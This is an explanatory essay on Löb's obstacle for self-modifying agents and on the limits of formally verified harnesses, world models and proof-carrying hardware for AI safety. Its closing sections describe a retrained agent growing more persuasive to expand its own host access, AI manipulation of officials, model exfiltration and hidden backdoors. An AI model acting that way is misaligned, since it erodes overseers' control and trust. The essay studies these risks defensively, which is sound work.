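A gate may also have to reject a successor for a reason unrelated to strange programs, even if the successor has the same policy, axioms and rules of reasoning as the system that would install it.

Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", which arithmetic can express. **Löb's theorem** says:

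$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway.

A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add the axiom "not $\varphi$" to get a theory $T'$. $T'$ proves that $\varphi$ is false, so it also proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$. $T'$ can also prove that if $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ produces no contradiction. So $T'$ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ produces a contradiction, $T$ already proves $\varphi$.

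Now consider an agent that takes an action $b$ only after proving $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ in $T$. It wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same theory. Before doing so, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe:

1. If the successor does $b$, it has found a proof of $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ in $T$. The agent can establish this by examining the successor's code.
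2. If $T$ proves $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, then $b$ is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor does $b$, then $b$ is safe.

The second step fails because, by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. If $T$ proved this statement for every action, it would also prove that connecting to other.example is safe. The agent acts on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor on the grounds that the successor will do the same.

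Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which can then do the same, according to *Tiling agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong.

The agent could avoid the second step if it could predict each of the successor's actions and prove them safe one by one. Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that this is unrealistic, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle. So the agent has to reason about the successor in general terms, and the obvious general argument is that the successor will act only on what it has proved.

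The obstacle is a result about agents that act only on formal proofs. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to work entirely this way. They study such agents because they consider them the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### Ways round the obstacle, and their costs

One way to avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus axioms stating that everything $T_k$ proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because each theory is used only to prove that a weaker one is sound. An agent that reasons in $T_{52}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_{51}$. If it is replaced weekly, the system reaches $T_0$ after a year and can't approve another successor by this argument. An agent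 that starts with a theory containing every $T_k$ could choose any $k$ for its first successor, but the number of further replacements would still be finite.

The lost axioms may not matter for simple policies, since proving that a program checks the host before connecting takes little arithmetic. The main drawback is that the chain has to end.

Another way is to keep a stronger theory $S$ outside the system. $S$ contains the axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. People can then use $S$ to prove once that every agent following the rule is safe, however many generations there are. No agent has to reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. But $S$ can't prove its own soundness either, so people must have some other reason to believe it. The agents also can't use the argument themselves, because they reason in $T$, so permission to install each successor has to come from outside the system.

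*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a step of this kind in the proof assistant HOL4. Fallenstein and Kumar work in higher-order logic, which they call outer HOL, and formally describe the same logic inside it as inner HOL. Their tool can conclude $\varphi$ in outer HOL from the fact that inner HOL proves $\varphi$.

An earlier theorem shows that whatever is provable in inner HOL is true in every model, meaning every interpretation of the inner symbols that satisfies the inner axioms. The tool then builds a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones. For the term "Suc x", the number after x, it proves that the inner term's value in the model is a faithful copy of the outer term's value, and it handles larger terms by combining such results for their parts. An inner proof of $\varphi$ therefore shows that $\varphi$ is true in this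 model, and so true outside it.

This model needs a collection of sets large enough to hold copies of the outer types. HOL can't prove that such a collection exists, because it would then prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. Set theorists have long studied this assumption, but if it turned out to be contradictory, the guarantees based on it would be worthless.

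The assumption also supports only one such step. Inner HOL doesn't have it, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL can't use it to approve another successor. To repeat the reasoning for systems that replace themselves many times, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of these cardinals, a technique they call model polymorphism. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation was difficult in ways that weren't obvious from the theory, mainly because HOL lets one definition apply to many types. The next goal was to build toy models of agents, so this work demonstrates the logical step but not a working self-modifying system.

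### When a fixed checker avoids the obstacle

Each version submits its code and a certificate to a fixed external checker. No version has to prove that the checker is sound, because people trust it on independent grounds. The payroll program's certificates show that the program tests the host before every connection. They contain no statements about proofs, so the step that Löb's theorem blocks never arises.

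The problem does arise if a new version acts on its own proofs. Suppose a later payroll program may contact any host it can prove acceptable under a complicated policy. Its certificate would have to show that hosts proved acceptable really are acceptable, and the checker's theory can't prove this about its own proofs. The owner can avoid the problem by sending each proposed connection, with its proof, to the external checker. The new version's certificate then only has to show that no connection bypasses the checker.

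The obstacle can also return when the system replaces the checker. Milawa avoided it by proving that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. Löb's theorem doesn't apply here because this proof only compares what the two checkers can prove, without claiming that what they prove is true. A checker with stronger axioms can't meet this condition, and the old checker has no other general way to establish that the new axioms are true, so someone outside the system has to decide whether to accept them. A Gödel machine, which may rewrite its own proof searcher, faces the obstacle if its justification for a new searcher is that whatever the searcher proves is true.

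How much the obstacle matters therefore depends on how much of the system may change. A comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, makes a similar point about learning systems. The commenter considers the obstacle important for unrestricted self-improvement up to superintelligence, but would prefer research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The commenter thinks the rest of the system could still become very capable under that assumption.

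## Would verified code make a self-improving AI system safe?

A fixed proof checker can keep a safety policy in force while a system rewrites its own code. But a modern AI system's behavior depends on its neural network's learned parameters as well as its code. The system can improve itself by changing either, and proof works much better for code.

### What a proof can establish about each part

| Part | Its job | What a proof can establish | What stays open |
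|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Turns the model's outputs into actions | Every action obeys the policy, whatever the model outputs | Which permitted actions the system takes |
| Tools the system writes | Do particular tasks, such as searching files | A tool stays within its permissions, or computes the right result | Whether using the tool is a good idea |
| Training and inference code | Adjusts the parameters, and computes outputs from them | The calculation matches its definition, up to rounding | Whether the resulting model behaves well |
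| Learned parameters | Determine the output for each input | For small networks, some exactly stated properties | Most of what people want from a language model |

Moon and Varshney verified a harness, and L3M restricts the tools that its agents write. Proofs about training and inference code are newer. In November 2026, researchers from Columbia University and the security company CertiK announced TensorLean, which verifies GPU kernels. These are small programs that do a model's heavy calculations on graphics processors, and are unrelated to proof kernels. TensorLean's proofs are in Lean and show that results stay within a set numerical tolerance. HeadTopics' *CertiK and Columbia University Reveal 25 Bugs in AI Kernels* reports that the team, by its own count, examined more than 100 kernels and found two bugs in DeepSeek's code and 23 in FlashAttention, a widely used library. Such bugs can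 be hard to notice because a wrong result can send a training run off course without crashing anything.

### Why correct code can run a harmful model

Take a network with a single unit that decides whether to pay an invoice. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the invoice matches an order, and $x_2$ is 1 if the sender calls it urgent. Otherwise they are 0. The network pays if

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b > 0$$

With $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = -1$, the program pays exactly the invoices that match an order. If the weights change to $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$, it pays every invoice marked urgent, including fraudulent ones. The program and the proof that it computes the formula correctly stay the same.

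Large networks work the same way. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ for the output they define on input $x$. A proof about the inference code establishes that, for a small tolerance $\delta$,

$$\forall \theta\ \forall x:\ |\mathrm{run}(\theta, x) - f_\theta(x)| \le \delta$$

This holds for every $\theta$, so it holds for harmful models too. To show that a particular model is safe, someone would have to prove that $f_\theta(x)$ is acceptable for every $x$.

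Verified training code has the same limitation. A proof can show that each training step reduces a chosen measure of error in the specified way. If that measure penalizes slow payment but ignores fraud, the code will meet its specification and still train a model that pays fraudsters quickly.

### Verifying the network itself

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can try to prove things about it directly. Many networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a small network computes

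$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

for inputs from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that the output is never above 1. Interval analysis puts the first term in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so it can only show that the output lies in [−1, 2]. Splitting into cases works better. If x ≤ 1, the second term is 0 and the output is x. If x > 1, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The claim is true in both cases.

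Each unit in a neural network that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, and 50 such units can produce about $10^{15}$. Verification tools avoid checking many of these cases, but they still can't handle networks the size of current language models. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned online guide, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases, for properties such as robustness to small changes in an input. That figure is only a rough estimate. Even a faster tool couldn't prove that a model's text is harmless, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text.

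For networks that control machines, a certificate can make the proof easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann writes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. Her alternative is to train a second function, the certificate, that gives each state of the grid a number. If the number is zero only at the desired state and keeps falling towards zero everywhere else, the grid settles at that state. The number resembles the shrinking quantity that proves a loop ends. Training finds the function, which is the hard part, and a small checker confirms that it has the required properties. The result still depends on the equations that describe the grid.

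Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a toy network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data.

### The case for refusing to run unproved code

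In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for such proofs wherever powerful AI could do serious damage. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. People therefore only need to check a superintelligent system's proofs, not outwit it. The checker can be short, and one for general mathematics takes just 300 lines of Python. AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people remain responsible for the specification.

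Their plan extends proof-carrying code to hardware. Graphics processors would run only code that comes with a proof that it follows agreed rules. Drones, laboratory machines and other devices would contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before every action, and further rules would control who may change the rules. If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread it would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any of these stages.

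Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be neural networks. They think that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. This is the most speculative part of the plan, because it isn't clear that a language model's abilities have a short algorithm, as addition does. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late.

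They also claim that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. The argument is correct for a finite machine, but the proof may amount to checking every state. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A property can therefore be true even though nobody could write out its proof, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

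### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

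Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot, and a small verified program limits its speed to 3 metres per second. The specification is that the robot can always stop before it reaches a person. The world model assumes that people stand still, that the sensors detect them at least 3 metres away, that the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds, and that they then slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. At speed $v$, the stopping distance in metres is at most

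$$0.1v + \frac{v^2}{4}$$

At 3 metres per second this is 2.55 metres, so the robot stops in time whatever the network does, and nobody has to verify the network.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't support guarantees like this for dangerous systems. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a back door that is cryptographically hard to detect. A million test miles without intervention give limited assurance about a self-driving car, because other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. A car that fails once per million miles on average also has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing. The researchers point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell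 below 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers developed better theory.

### What became of these plans

Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect rapid progress in automated proof. When they wrote, the best result they could cite was a system that proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in one collection. By November 2026, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, AI agents had translated a reference work of some 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of checked Lean. But graphics processors still run unverified code, and Tegmark's published example of extracting an algorithm covers only a toy problem.

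ARIA's £59 million programme, which Dalrymple launched, was an attempt to build the three-part framework. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) says that the agency has since stopped a planned machine-learning project because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. Ammann reports that the project's £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. ARIA also dropped the next round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become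 less likely.

The programme now pays teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software. Awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. As of mid-November 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call, so there are no results to judge. Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has also turned to ordinary software, and Metz reports that he now co-leads a start-up that aims to verify it.

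### Can a model capture the physical world?

The warehouse proof remains valid if somebody spills water on the floor, but the robot may still hit a person, because it needs up to 4.8 metres to stop if the water halves its braking. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that this gap between the model and the world defeats the more ambitious plans. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool's guarantee covered only the software. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

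Living things are much harder to model than landers. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also need accurate starting data, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

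A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that some of the proposals address much narrower questions. For example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens only has to compare each order with a list, which doesn't require simulating the body. This is a fair reply, but this guarantee doesn't cover a new virus.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend cautious models that allow for more than is likely to happen. If the warehouse model assumes wet-floor braking, a speed limit of 2.3 metres per second keeps the stopping distance below 2.9 metres. The robot is slower but safe on both floors. Dickson objects that the proposals promise failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also accepts a bound on the probability of failure. That bound can be hard to justify. Engineers can measure braking on many floors, but nobody can measure a safe margin for the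 effects of an unknown virus. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. For most machines, the model is more likely to be wrong because it omits an ordinary condition, such as a wet floor.

A system could learn its world model from data. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that such a model can predict accurately and still be unsafe, and that its errors can persist through updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned world models that can also be formally analyzed, with measured limits on their error. It describes a research vision, not a working system.

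Dickson's last objection is that even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Checking would take continual physical inspection. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem and mentions cryptographic proofs and supply-chain security as partial answers.

### Harms without a specification

Harm still has no agreed formal definition. To make one bad definition matter less, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications. This doesn't help if all of them omit the same harm. Ammann also mentions limiting how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. As with other safety properties, a system could satisfy this rule by doing nothing, for example by ignoring a treatable patient.

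AI can help write specifications, but according to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs, warn that this can give developers a false sense of security. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. This would be valuable, but it leaves the harder requirements to be defined later.

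Persuasion is a particular problem because it works through outputs that the policy has to allow. An agent allowed to write to staff can send a false but convincing message. Dickson notes that even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and that a model of the harm would have to include the minds of unknown readers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to manipulate people, so they would put the most dangerous decisions under rules in secure hardware instead of leaving them to a few officials. Under such rules, a persuaded official couldn't launch a weapon alone. But people must still write and update the rules, and an AI could try to persuade them too.

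### Proving what agents can reach

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verified software but object to treating it as a solution to AI safety as a whole. Gekker and colleagues take a similar view in their July 2026 agenda, writing that formal verification "cannot eliminate all risks" but can secure large parts of the systems around a model. They also note that several AI agents make poor substitutes for human reviewers because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, a weakness that proofs don't have.

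One project that Gekker and colleagues suggest is a verified limit on how much data an agent can upload. If the limit were 100 megabytes a day, stealing a model whose parameters take up a terabyte would take about 27 years. An agent could still upload a small customer database in an afternoon, or send a manipulative email, which takes up only a few kilobytes. Other projects include verified isolation between computers in a data centre, strict boundaries between agents that share machines, and logs that provably record everything. Gekker and colleagues think that AI companies could start with their own internal agents, because a company that controls the whole data centre can inspect all its traffic. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that he could benefit from these recommendations.

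### A verified harness with a model that retrains itself

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and writes to its staff. Its harness has a proof that reaches down to the machine code. The agent can connect only to listed hosts, can pay out at most £10,000 a day, and can't change the harness, the policy or the log. Every week it retrains its own parameters on records of its work, with a reward for each request that staff approve.

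| Claim | After retraining |
|---|---|
| It connects only to listed hosts | Still guaranteed, because the proof allows the model any output |
| It pays out at most £10,000 a day | Still guaranteed, because the harness keeps the total |
| The log records every action | Still guaranteed, because the harness writes the log |
| The training followed the specified procedure | Guaranteed only if the training code also has a proof |
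| It pays only genuine invoices | Not guaranteed |
| Its messages to staff are honest | Not guaranteed |
| It would pass last week's safety tests | Unknown, because the tests examined different parameters |

The guarantees survive only under three conditions. The new parameters must enter the system purely as numbers, because some file formats for saved models can run code when a program opens them. Training must run inside the harness, since a training job with its own network connection would bypass the policy. And no part of the policy may rely on the model's judgement. If the harness uses the model to decide whether an email contains personal data, retraining can change the result.

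Even under these conditions, the agent could lose up to £3.65 million a year to fraud without breaking a rule. The reward could also make it better at persuasion. For example, staff might approve 10 per cent of its requests to add a host to the list in the first month and 60 per cent a year later. A human legitimately makes each addition, so every theorem about the harness remains true even as the agent can reach more hosts.

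Tests can cover part of this gap. If a new version handles 3,000 randomly chosen fraudulent invoices and pays none of them, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it would pay fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices of that kind. But the result applies only to that version, so the company must repeat the test every week, and the fraudsters may change their methods between tests.

The three positions would lead to different decisions about this agent. If Tegmark and Omohundro's rule covered the model itself, the hardware would block the new parameters until somebody had turned them into code with a proof. With current methods, that would end the retraining. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework would allow the retraining if the world model covered every relevant effect of the agent, including how easily it can persuade staff, but nobody has such a model. Gekker and colleagues' approach would keep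 the proved limits, let the agent retrain, and rely on monitoring and human review to catch fraud and manipulation within those limits.
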